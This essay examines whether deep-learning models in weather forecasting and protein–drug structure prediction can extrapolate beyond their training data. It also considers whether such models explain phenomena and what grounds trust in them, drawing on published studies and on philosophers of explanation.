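Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the strength of gravity and f is a small term for the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre, in the latitudes where hurricanes are common, a wind of 30 metres per second requires the surface to slope by about 2 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 60 metres per second requires a slope of nearly 8 metres per kilometre. The rule covers both weak and strong storms, so a forecaster that had learned it from weak storms could apply it to Category 5 storms.

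FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. But the networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly and still forecast strong cyclones fairly well, so the missing balance doesn't explain why the other networks failed. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing it would be enough to fix them. The results do show that a network can predict a cyclone's course reasonably well without reproducing one of the main laws that cyclones obey.

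### Reusing storms from elsewhere

The result changed when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also had some success in that basin. This was the easier test, because the Atlantic supplied only about 9 per cent of the deleted cyclones, compared with about 51 per cent from the western Pacific.

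Researchers call this translocation, meaning that a network reuses in one place a pattern it learned in another. The term comes from *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, a 2025 study of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. GraphCast, another learned forecaster, predicted the rainfall eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the highest in the training data for the region. The study attributed the forecast's success to GraphCast's training on similar or stronger storms elsewhere, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker ones near Dubai.

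Translocation is a real but limited success on the transfer test. It surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly reveal where on the globe each storm is, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Weight sharing probably helps, as it did in the copying task, since such networks apply many of the same weights at every point on the map. But translocation only works if a comparable storm has happened somewhere, so it can't help predict a cyclone stronger than any on record in any ocean.

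Unfamiliar cases can be hard to define in weather forecasting. A record July temperature for London would be unremarkable in Baghdad, so it lies outside the range of the training data for London but inside the range for the planet.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted an event as a local record if it exceeded everything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid point and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three learned models that output a single forecast, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based run.

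The learned models mostly did better than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their temperatures were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as though their predictions were softly capped near the most extreme value in training. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records hardly at all.

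Networks may extrapolate badly, but the way researchers score forecasts also matters. Suppose that, given the available information, there is a 90 per cent chance of 35 degrees tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of 41, and that the record high is 40. A network trained to minimize squared error should predict the average, 35.6. Over many such days its average squared error is 3.24, compared with 32.4 for someone who always predicts 41. But if we score only the days that broke the record, the network's forecast is 5.4 degrees too low and the person who always predicts 41 is exactly right.

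Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert, Zhang (who also led the study of records) and colleagues examined its effect on forecasts for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They replaced Fuxi with a newer model, Aurora, and counted false alarms as well as misses. Their figures for heat records were as follows.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that were false alarms | Records predicted per actual record |
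|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records partly because it predicted 50% more records than occurred. It had the smallest errors when the researchers scored only actual records, but at longer ranges it did worse than all the learned models on a score that included false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, since it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues also measured how much information the forecasts contained after correcting for tendencies such as overprediction, and found the models roughly equal. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi had the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

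But averaging doesn't explain everything. A physics-based run predicts one possible outcome instead of the average. In the example, an ideal run would predict 41 degrees on one day in ten, but those days would match the actual record days only by chance. On record days it would be 6 degrees too low nine times out of ten, which is again 5.4 degrees on average. To do better on record days, a model has to predict records too often or predict more accurately when they will occur. HRES predicted heat records too often. For cold and wind, it predicted about the right number of records and still generally had the smallest errors on actual records.

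HRES may have better information about these events, or the networks may stay closer to familiar weather than averaging requires. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison data may also favour HRES slightly, because the data came from the same forecasting system. Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid the dilemma by weighing hits against false alarms at a range of thresholds, and HRES still did better than GraphCast.

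The growth of the errors with the margin is also ambiguous. If temperatures follow a bell curve around a normal value μ, and a forecaster can predict a share s of their variation, then on days when the temperature turns out to be y, even an ideal forecast falls short on average by

(1 − s) · (y − μ).

With s = 0.9, the forecast is 1 degree too low on a day 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low on a day 15 degrees above. The error grows in proportion to the departure from normal, with no upper limit. The much smaller growth in HRES's errors is therefore better evidence of a problem with the networks than the growth in the networks' own errors.

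### Forecasts that give probabilities

Wessel and colleagues tested only systems that produce many possible outcomes, which avoided comparing an average with a single run. For records in 2022, their results were the opposite of Zhang and colleagues'. Three days ahead, FGN's error in predicting whether a heat record would be broken was 24 per cent lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent lower. Depending on the forecast range, 39 to 45 per cent of actual records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN.

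Some of that gap has little to do with learning, because the physics-based runs were too similar to one another. Routine statistical correction reduced the share of records they missed to between 9 and 16 per cent, as low as FGN's. FGN still assigned probabilities to records better than the corrected ensemble did.

The learned models' advantage also depended on the comparison data. ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather and ERA5 often differed on which events were records, and the learned models lost most of their advantage when the researchers judged them by ERA5. The learned models were again more accurate when judged by measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin than with the operational estimate. FGN's error for records was 10 per cent lower than the ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 per cent lower at 84.

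Learned forecasters can predict local heat records better than a leading physics-based system. This refutes the claim that networks must do worse on records, but it doesn't contradict the result on withheld cyclones. Many local records have counterparts elsewhere in the training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. They also studied only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind.

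Tropical cyclones are a harder test, and the newer models have improved on them unevenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, particularly early in the forecast, while the ensemble was closer. The networks may have learned this bias from their training data, ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

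The networks preserved the tendency for stronger winds to go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's estimate of the actual weather. FGN's training scored each quantity at each place separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relation right. Using ranks kept a general weakness in the winds from affecting the correlation, but ranks capture only the order of the storms. A network could order every storm correctly and still violate the balance between wind and pressure, as FourCastNet did.

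### Keeping the physics, or changing the inputs

One remedy is to keep the physical equations and use a network only for what they leave out. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes one such model, NeuralGCM, which solves standard equations for wind, temperature, air mass and water on a coarse grid. A network trained on ERA5 occasionally corrects the result for processes that are too small for the grid or missing from the equations. The equations hold for a storm of any strength, but the learned corrections could be wrong for a storm unlike those in training.

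Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM to construct a gray swan. They searched for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm reached 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940, and a version of the model with a finer grid gave 929. The hybrid can evidently produce storms beyond the usual range, but there are no observations to check this one against. For the real Fiona, the coarse version gave a pressure of around 985 hPa for most of the period, while the true value was about 930 to 935. Its grid points were some 300 kilometres apart, too far to resolve the centre of a hurricane. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming that hybrids solve the problem of unseen extremes until a test like theirs has shown it.

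Another way of combining a network with a physics-based model has produced a clearer measured gain. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) estimated how often very rare heat waves occur in a simplified physics-based climate model. They trained a network on 100 simulated years, but on its own it misjudged even heat waves that occur about once a decade. They then ran 400 physics-based simulations in parallel and used the network's short forecasts to judge which were heading for a heat wave. At intervals they duplicated the promising simulations, dropped others and adjusted the probabilities to account for these changes.

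This gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, which the researchers checked against 50,000 ordinary simulations. Without the network, 400 simulations gave reliable frequencies only for heat waves no rarer than about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, the method reduced computation by a factor of up to about 100, though by one measure the factor for France was only 10 to 25. The extrapolation came from the physical equations, and the network only had to rank the candidates, which didn't require predicting their temperatures accurately.

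Another remedy leaves the network alone and changes its inputs, as logarithms did for Kepler's law. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, about 7 per cent more per degree. At 25 degrees a cubic metre holds at most 23 grams. At 29 degrees it can hold nearly 29, so air that is 90 per cent saturated contains about 26 grams, more than a network trained on air no warmer than 25 degrees would ever have received. Relative humidity divides the actual amount by the maximum:

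relative humidity = water vapour present / most the air can hold at that temperature.

In these terms the warmer air is at 90 per cent, a familiar value. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2024), Tom Beucler and colleagues rescaled humidity and other inputs in this way for networks that stand in for small-scale processes, such as clouds, in climate models. The networks stayed accurate in much warmer simulated climates, where networks with the ordinary inputs failed. The tests covered the networks' individual predictions, not long climate simulations with the networks built in. The method also depends on a person knowing which ratio stays meaningful as the climate warms. Nobody has an equally simple ratio that would make a Category 5 cyclone look like a Category 2.

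### Altering a drug's binding site

Chemists have asked a similar question about networks that predict how a drug attaches to a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar networks take the protein's amino acid sequence and the drug's chemical structure, and predict the positions of the atoms in both. They learned largely from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

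In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill published *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, which tested four co-folding networks by altering the pocket where a protein binds a small molecule, so that the molecule should no longer bind well. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. In one version they replaced the amino acids around ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket. The networks mostly kept placing ATP where the pocket had been, in some cases so close to the protein that atoms overlapped.

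The archive helps explain this because it consists almost entirely of combinations that did bind. Whether a molecule binds therefore hardly varies in training, just as the star's mass never varied for the Sun's planets. The rest of the altered sequence still resembles CDK2 and its many relatives, which usually have something in that pocket. A network that had learned to recognize the family and put the molecule in the usual place would do very well on ordinary test cases.

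The test is a little unfair because these networks have to place the molecule somewhere. They can report low confidence, but they can't output that the molecule doesn't bind. The correct answers also came from chemical reasoning, not from measurements of the altered proteins, some of which might not fold properly. But two atoms can't occupy the same space, so the overlaps are hard to excuse.

These networks pass the other two tests to some extent. They summarize a large archive well enough to predict new structures, and they apply what they learn from one protein to its relatives, as FourCastNet applied what it learned about cyclones in one ocean to another. Like FourCastNet, they fail when the change of condition has no counterpart in the training data. Other regions often supply the missing examples for weather, but researchers would have to add examples of failed drug binding themselves,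 and chemists seldom publish structures of molecules that did not bind.

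## How abstraction relates to explanation

GenCast can forecast a heat wave, but its temperature maps don't show why it is coming. A physics-based forecast is hardly easier to understand, because it calculates the motion of the air at millions of points, and a full record of the calculation wouldn't show which steps mattered. The critics assume that an explanation has to be abstract, and conclude that a network without an abstract model can't provide one. It isn't obvious why leaving out details should help explain something, since a fuller description contains more of the truth.

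### Three quantities instead of 6 × 10²³ molecules

Gas in a closed container shows what we gain by leaving things out. The ideal gas law relates the pressure P to the volume V, the amount of gas n and the absolute temperature T:

PV = nRT,

where R is a constant, 8.314 in standard units. One mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, at 300 K (27 °C) in 24.9 litres has a pressure of

P = 1 × 8.314 × 300 / 0.0249 ≈ 100,000 pascals,

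which is about normal air pressure. The calculation needs three quantities. A full description of the gas would need six numbers for every molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity.

The law follows from the way molecules hit the walls. In a box of length L, a molecule that moves towards an end wall at speed v hits it once every 2L/v seconds. If its mass is m, each bounce transfers a momentum of 2mv, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces of N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives

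P = N · m · (average of v²) / V.

Temperature is a measure of m · (average of v²), so writing the pressure in terms of temperature gives the gas law. If someone pushes the wall in to half the container's length and keeps the temperature the same, every molecule hits the wall twice as often, and the pressure doubles to 200,000 pascals.

The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that explanations answer what-if questions by showing how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed its causes. The gas law gives 200,000 pascals if we heat the gas to 600 K instead of compressing it, and 50,000 if half of it leaks out. We couldn't answer either question from a list of every molecule's position at one instant without much more calculation. On this account, abstraction helps because a rule with few variables covers many possible changes.

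In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts from the complete causal story and removes every detail that the outcome doesn't depend on, leaving only the difference-makers. If two molecules of the gas swapped places, the pressure would stay the same, so including their positions in the explanation would wrongly suggest that they matter. The derivation above also ignores collisions between molecules, which happen constantly. Strevens thinks this makes the explanation better, because it signals that collisions make no difference to the pressure.

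Irrelevant detail can ruin an explanation. In the standard example, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, all salt that has had a spell cast on it dissolves in water, but the spell can't explain why a particular spoonful dissolved. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart therefore requires explanations to contain no irrelevant information, whichever theory of explanation one prefers.

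Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the conditions. If we squeeze a mole of nitrogen into 0.05 litres, its pressure is roughly double what the ideal gas law gives, mostly because the molecules take up much of the space. An explanation of that pressure has to include their size.

### Short rules that don't explain and long stories that do

A compact rule can be accurate without explaining anything. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's, roughly follow

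a = 0.4 + 0.3 · 2ᵏ,

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. For k = 6 the formula gives 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. The asteroid Ceres later filled the gap at k = 3. The rule finally failed with Neptune, which should have been at 38.8 and is at 30.07.

Before that failure, the formula had compressed the data and extrapolated successfully. But it doesn't show how any orbit would change if something else changed, and astronomers know of no mechanism that would produce it. Similarly, Beisbart points out that fitting a bell curve to people's heights describes how they vary but doesn't explain why.

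Even the gas law explains only in some directions. For a sealed, rigid tank, we can calculate the temperature from the pressure, as T = PV/(nR), but the gas is hot because someone heated it, not because its pressure is high. The equation doesn't include this difference, and we need to know what can change what before we can use it to explain. A network could predict the temperature perfectly from a pressure gauge without learning anything about what can change what.

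Conversely, some good explanations are long and specific. People with sickle-cell disease have haemoglobin with valine instead of glutamic acid at the sixth place in a chain of 146 amino acids. This creates a sticky patch on the molecule. When the molecules give up their oxygen, they stick together in long fibres, which bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, and the bent cells block small blood vessels. This explanation isn't a small set of variables with a rule that carries over to other diseases, and replacing its details with "a faulty protein" would make it worse. The explanation is also hard to vary, as Deutsch's standard requires, because a different amino acid or place would usually have different effects.

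Strevens could fairly reply that this account is abstract too, since it leaves out where each blood cell was. But "abstract" then means only that an explanation omits irrelevant details, which is a much weaker requirement than the compact law the critics ask for. An explanation has to identify what makes a difference, and a compact law is one common way to do that, so the inference from "no abstract model" to "no explanation" is weaker than it looks.

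### Whether people can learn from a network they can't read

A network might be sensitive to the right causes in a form that nobody can read. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can still use such a network to understand a phenomenon. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world.

She begins with a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board was segregated. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they had done so anywhere. Limited evidence about real people's preferences appeared about twenty years later, and nobody could have got it by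 studying the coins' moves more closely.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma in photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks this network can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicted 78 medical conditions from health records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of tests reveals little. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions instead of the disease.

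The remaining network guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 per cent of the time, and which of two women 83 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But many of the features it used, such as grooming, had nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

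The comparison makes a good case that outside evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Medical knowledge about moles supports the melanoma network only if that network bases its answers on the mole. No amount of medical research on moles would have revealed the problem with the skin-cancer network that relied on rulers. Sullivan partly allows for this. She thinks scientists can do without the finer details but need a general idea of what a network responds to, which they can get from indirect tests, such as maps of the parts of a picture that most affect the answer.

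### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart asks for more than this. He considers a scientist who has trained an ordinary network, knows little about its inner workings and has used it to predict an event. To understand why the event happens, she needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must also accept it, with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it about slightly different cases.

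To see whether the network supplies an explanation, Beisbart writes its prediction as an argument: the input is true of the system, the system behaves as the network's function f describes, and therefore the output is true. The second premise might break down into laws or causes, or it might be a collection of correlations. Someone who has only trained and run the network can't tell which. This problem doesn't arise with a traditional weather simulation, because its programmers know they put in the equations of fluid motion, even if the calculation is hard to follow.

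The scientist therefore fails the other conditions too. She may believe that the network contains a correct explanation, but she can't reason from an explanation she can't state. She could run the network again to see what it predicts in other cases, but Beisbart replies that any understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together, and that perhaps neither would have an explanation.

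The output is also often at the wrong level of detail. A weather network produces long lists of numbers, and a thunderstorm is a pattern that many different lists share. Most of the numbers are irrelevant to why there was a storm, just as the positions of molecules are irrelevant to the pressure of a gas.

Researchers have sometimes shown that a network contains an explanation. In a 2023 study that Beisbart discusses, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the observed orbits of the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravity from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

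He also accepts that running a model many times can provide material for an explanation. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), for example, discuss a machine-learning model, though not a deep network, that estimated global temperature from the factors that heat or cool the atmosphere. It reproduced the observed warming only when the researchers included the human contribution. This result answers the kind of what-if question Woodward has in mind, and such answers are easy to get from a trained network.

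A network's answers about what would happen if an input changed are reliable only if the network still works under the changed condition. The networks trained without strong cyclones did not meet this requirement. Changing one input must also leave the other causes unchanged. A network might predict a storm from a falling barometer, and changing the reading in its input would change the forecast, but moving the needle on a real barometer would not prevent the storm.

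Beisbart also allows that if a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be reasonable to infer that it had picked up real laws or causes. He thinks current networks are generally too narrow to support this inference. Language models are much broader, but their training texts already contain scientists' explanations.

### When prediction runs ahead of concepts

In the gas law, every symbol stands for something in the gas. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, points out that researchers don't use a network's weights to represent anything in the system it predicts. In this sense he treats networks as instruments, which can predict well even though most of their parts have no assigned meaning. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, compares them to highly idealized models. A network's inputs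 and outputs stand for real quantities, but we have no general reason to assume that the units in between do. Researchers have found some that do in particular networks, as with the angles in clock addition, but only by looking for them and testing them.

Boge nevertheless thinks that networks develop something that works like a concept. In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt describe a network that predicted the motion of a simulated pendulum from its past positions. All the information had to pass through a layer with only a few units, which came to represent the two constants in the pendulum's equation, one for the restoring force and one for the damping. A similar network received the positions of the Sun and planets as seen from the Earth, and the units in the corresponding layer came to represent angles as seen from the Sun.

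In another of their examples, a network picked out signs of a hypothetical new particle among ordinary collisions. Physicists suspected it was using a particle's mass, which was not one of its inputs. They reweighted the collisions so that every value of the mass was equally common, and the network could no longer pick out the signal.

In all these cases, people recognized what the network had found because they already had the concept. The physicists could remove the information about mass only because they knew about mass. Boge worries about networks that succeed by using a feature nobody has a concept for. He names the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. An "Actually Smart Hans" would be a network that had found something real that nobody could identify.

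Scientists have sometimes discovered a pattern long before anyone could explain it. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and Newton explained it in 1687. Kepler had stated the law in terms of distance and period, so Newton had a definite pattern to explain. A theorist would not have one if the discovery were an unnamed feature spread across thousands of a network's weights.

### Trading understanding for accuracy

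In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2018) argues that neuroscientists are already making this trade. One example is software that reads activity in the brain's motor cortex and uses it to move a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing rate falls off as the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. The method represents each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, scales the arrow by how far the firing rate is above or below normal, and adds up the arrows.

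If four neurons prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the intended movement is at 30°, their scaled rates are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to 1.73 along 0° and 1 along 90°, which is a movement at 30°, as intended. The method also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread. Adding a second neuron that prefers 0° would change the result to about 21°.

Anyone who understands the method can tell which way this error will go without doing the sum. Chirimuuta, following the philosopher Henk de Regt, uses that ability to test whether a model is intelligible. The gas law passes too, since we can tell that squeezing a gas will raise its pressure before we calculate by how much. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions of the 1986 method are false, yet it worked surprisingly well for decades. Network models of neurons predict much more accurately, but even their designers often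 can't see how the models arrive at a prediction.

The trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility may hold mainly for familiar conditions. The orbit experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this trade-off, since the force was harder to read in the more accurate network. But the formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from their dark-matter network was more accurate than the network on the densest halos. Chirimuuta also treats intelligibility as relative to what scientists know and can do, so a model that is unintelligible now may become intelligible later.

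Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025), in *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, looked for a known equation inside a network they had trained to predict how a very thin gas flows through a regular grid of cylinders. In such a gas, molecules can travel as far between collisions as a cylinder is wide, so the usual equations of fluid flow, which ignore individual molecules, stop working. Physicists instead use the Boltzmann equation, which describes how the molecules' velocities are distributed. The researchers trained the network on simulations based on this equation and also penalized predictions that violated two general equations of fluid motion.

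Tucny and colleagues expected the weights to show some trace of this physics, such as strong connections mainly between neighbouring points. But the weights they examined, from the first and last of the network's deep layers, looked like random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The researchers suggest that the network and the traditional simulation reach the same result in largely different ways, and ask whether insight might become desirable but not necessary.

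This is weak evidence that the network contains no physical structure. A graph of how often each weight occurs doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Tucny and colleagues reply that multiplying random-looking layers together gives something equally random, but this need not be true of layers trained together. For example, one layer could rotate its input by 37° and the next rotate it back. With a hundred dimensions instead of two, the weights of an arbitrary rotation would look like draws from a bell curve, yet the two layers together would return every input unchanged. Whatever the network contains, physicists can explain this flow with the Boltzmann equation.

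### Explaining one answer or the whole method

Most tools for explainability are meant to explain the network. A popular kind is the local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network around a single input. The best-known version, LIME, was the work of Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple formula g, usually a weighted sum, by minimizing

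Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the network's answer for the copy z, and w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a network that told wolves from huskies, and found that the network was relying on snow in the background.

Suppose that a network has learned the gas law perfectly for one mole of gas, and we ask for a local surrogate at 24.9 litres and 300 K. With volume in litres, the result is approximately

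P ≈ 100,200 − 4,020 · (V − 24.9) + 334 · (T − 300).

At 25.9 litres and 300 K the surrogate gives 96,200 pascals, very close to the true 96,300. At half the original volume it gives 150,000 instead of 200,000. At 60 litres it gives −41,000, a negative pressure, whereas the gas law gives about 42,000.

The program fitted the surrogate only to nearby cases, so the surrogate isn't faulty. But any network that gives the same answers near 24.9 litres would have the same surrogate, even one that has learned only a straight line. We therefore can't use a surrogate to judge whether a network will be right about distant cases, which is what the critics doubt. The surrogate also depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. A straight line through the gas law's values at 20 and 30 litres falls by about 4,160 pascals per litre, while one through its values at 10 and 40 litres falls by about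 6,240.

An account of the algorithm a network uses is much more informative than a local surrogate. The account that Nanda and colleagues gave for clock addition covers every pair of numbers. It also lets researchers predict the effects of changing the network itself, such as by removing one of the frequencies. Researchers can test such accounts using causal abstraction. But they have complete accounts only for very small networks, whereas they can fit a local surrogate to almost any network in minutes.

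### From the network to the phenomenon

Explaining a network's answers can be very different from explaining the phenomenon. The wolf classifier's reliance on snow explains its answers well, but it doesn't explain what makes an animal a wolf.

An explanation of a network can also explain the phenomenon if the network makes its predictions from quantities that make a difference in the world. Researchers could read energy from the pendulum network even though the network didn't use it, so being able to read a quantity from a network isn't enough. They also need the outside evidence Sullivan asks for. For a causal explanation, this should include evidence that changing the quantity in the world has the effect it has in the network. Finally, people have to be able to state the rule and reason with it, as Beisbart and Chirimuuta require. Once they can, the rule explains the phenomenon and they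 no longer need the network.

The formula for dark matter is a partial explanation. According to the formula, a halo's surroundings are denser when its neighbours are heavier or closer, and astronomers can read it and calculate with it. But they can't tell from the formula whether heavy neighbours contribute to the density or are just common in regions that were already dense. Researchers could test this by rerunning the simulation with a neighbouring halo removed and checking whether the density changes as the formula predicts.

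## Whether trust needs an abstract model

The critics conclude that people should put only limited trust in deep networks. Trust in a network is warranted if the person relying on it has good reasons to expect it to perform well in the cases at hand. If a hospital adopts a network without checking whether it works on the hospital's own patients, the hospital's trust is unwarranted even if the network happens to do well. People most often rely on a network because of its record on test cases.

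### How far a track record reaches

Suppose that a network makes no errors on 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the error rate p were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors would be 5 per cent, and it would be lower for higher error rates. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

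The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose that 5 per cent of the cases in use are of an untested kind, such as images from a new type of scanner. For all the test shows, the network could get every one of them wrong, so the limit on its overall error rate rises to

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

Testing three million more cases of the old kind would lower the upper limit on the overall error rate only to about 5 per cent. But 300 error-free cases from the new scanner would limit the error rate for its images to 1 per cent and the overall rate to about 0.15 per cent, although confidence would fall to about 90 per cent because the limit for either scanner could be wrong. A few hundred well-chosen tests can therefore be more useful than millions of others, but testers can choose them only if they know that the type of scanner might matter.

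The mathematical theory of learning has the same restriction. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, explain that performance in this theory is usually measured as an average over a distribution of cases that doesn't change after training. They also cite a theorem that no learning algorithm works well for every possible distribution, so any firm limit on a network's errors must rest on assumptions about the data.

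### Knowing where a model should hold

An abstract model can give people a reason to trust a prediction about a case unlike any they have tested. Anyone who reads T² = a³/M can see that a planet's orbital period depends on its distance from its star and the star's mass, but not on what the planet is made of. The derivation assumes that the star is much heavier than the planet and that no other body pulls strongly on either. An astronomer can check these conditions before applying the formula to a newly discovered planet, and can avoid using it for a planet that passes close to a second star.

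Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that scientific models generally differ from deep networks in having defined limits. Scientists usually define where a model applies in terms of quantities they can measure, so they can withhold a prediction when a case falls outside those limits. Developers almost never do this for deep networks, and it would be hard to do because they don't know which input features a network has learned to use.

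According to Scorzato, the reliability of a prediction depends on all the assumptions behind it, and data alone can't establish them. A scientific model needs relatively few assumptions, and he estimates that a typical model takes between 100 and 10,000 characters to write down, including the background science it relies on. For a network, he counts everything that could affect its predictions. Different starting weights can lead to different training results, so he includes every starting weight, which makes the list of assumptions far too long for anyone to examine.

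He doesn't expect people to follow every step of a calculation, as long as they know the equations that determine the steps and which details of the program have little effect on the results.

The counting argument seems weaker than Scorzato suggests. Programmers normally generate the starting weights with a short program and a single number, called a seed. Anyone with both can recreate them, and Scorzato leaves the training data out of the count, so a full statement of the network's assumptions could be quite short. But the seed doesn't help anyone work out which details matter. Without knowing that, people can't tell in which new cases the network should still work, however short the list of assumptions is.

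*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a more practical case for models that people can read. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a program whose formula is a trade secret, to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, are about as accurate. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. If they could read the formula, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

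A complicated model also creates more opportunities for mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin doesn't think a separate explanation of a black box solves the problem. If the explanation always agreed with the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, they don't know when it disagrees. An explanation that agrees closely can still mislead them about how the black box works. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

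She has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), such a rule would probably exclude black boxes from nearly all high-stakes decisions.

The case for readable models depends largely on how often they are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin's claim that they often are is most convincing for tables of meaningful quantities, such as ages and numbers of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. She accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images, but thinks designers can make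 even image networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

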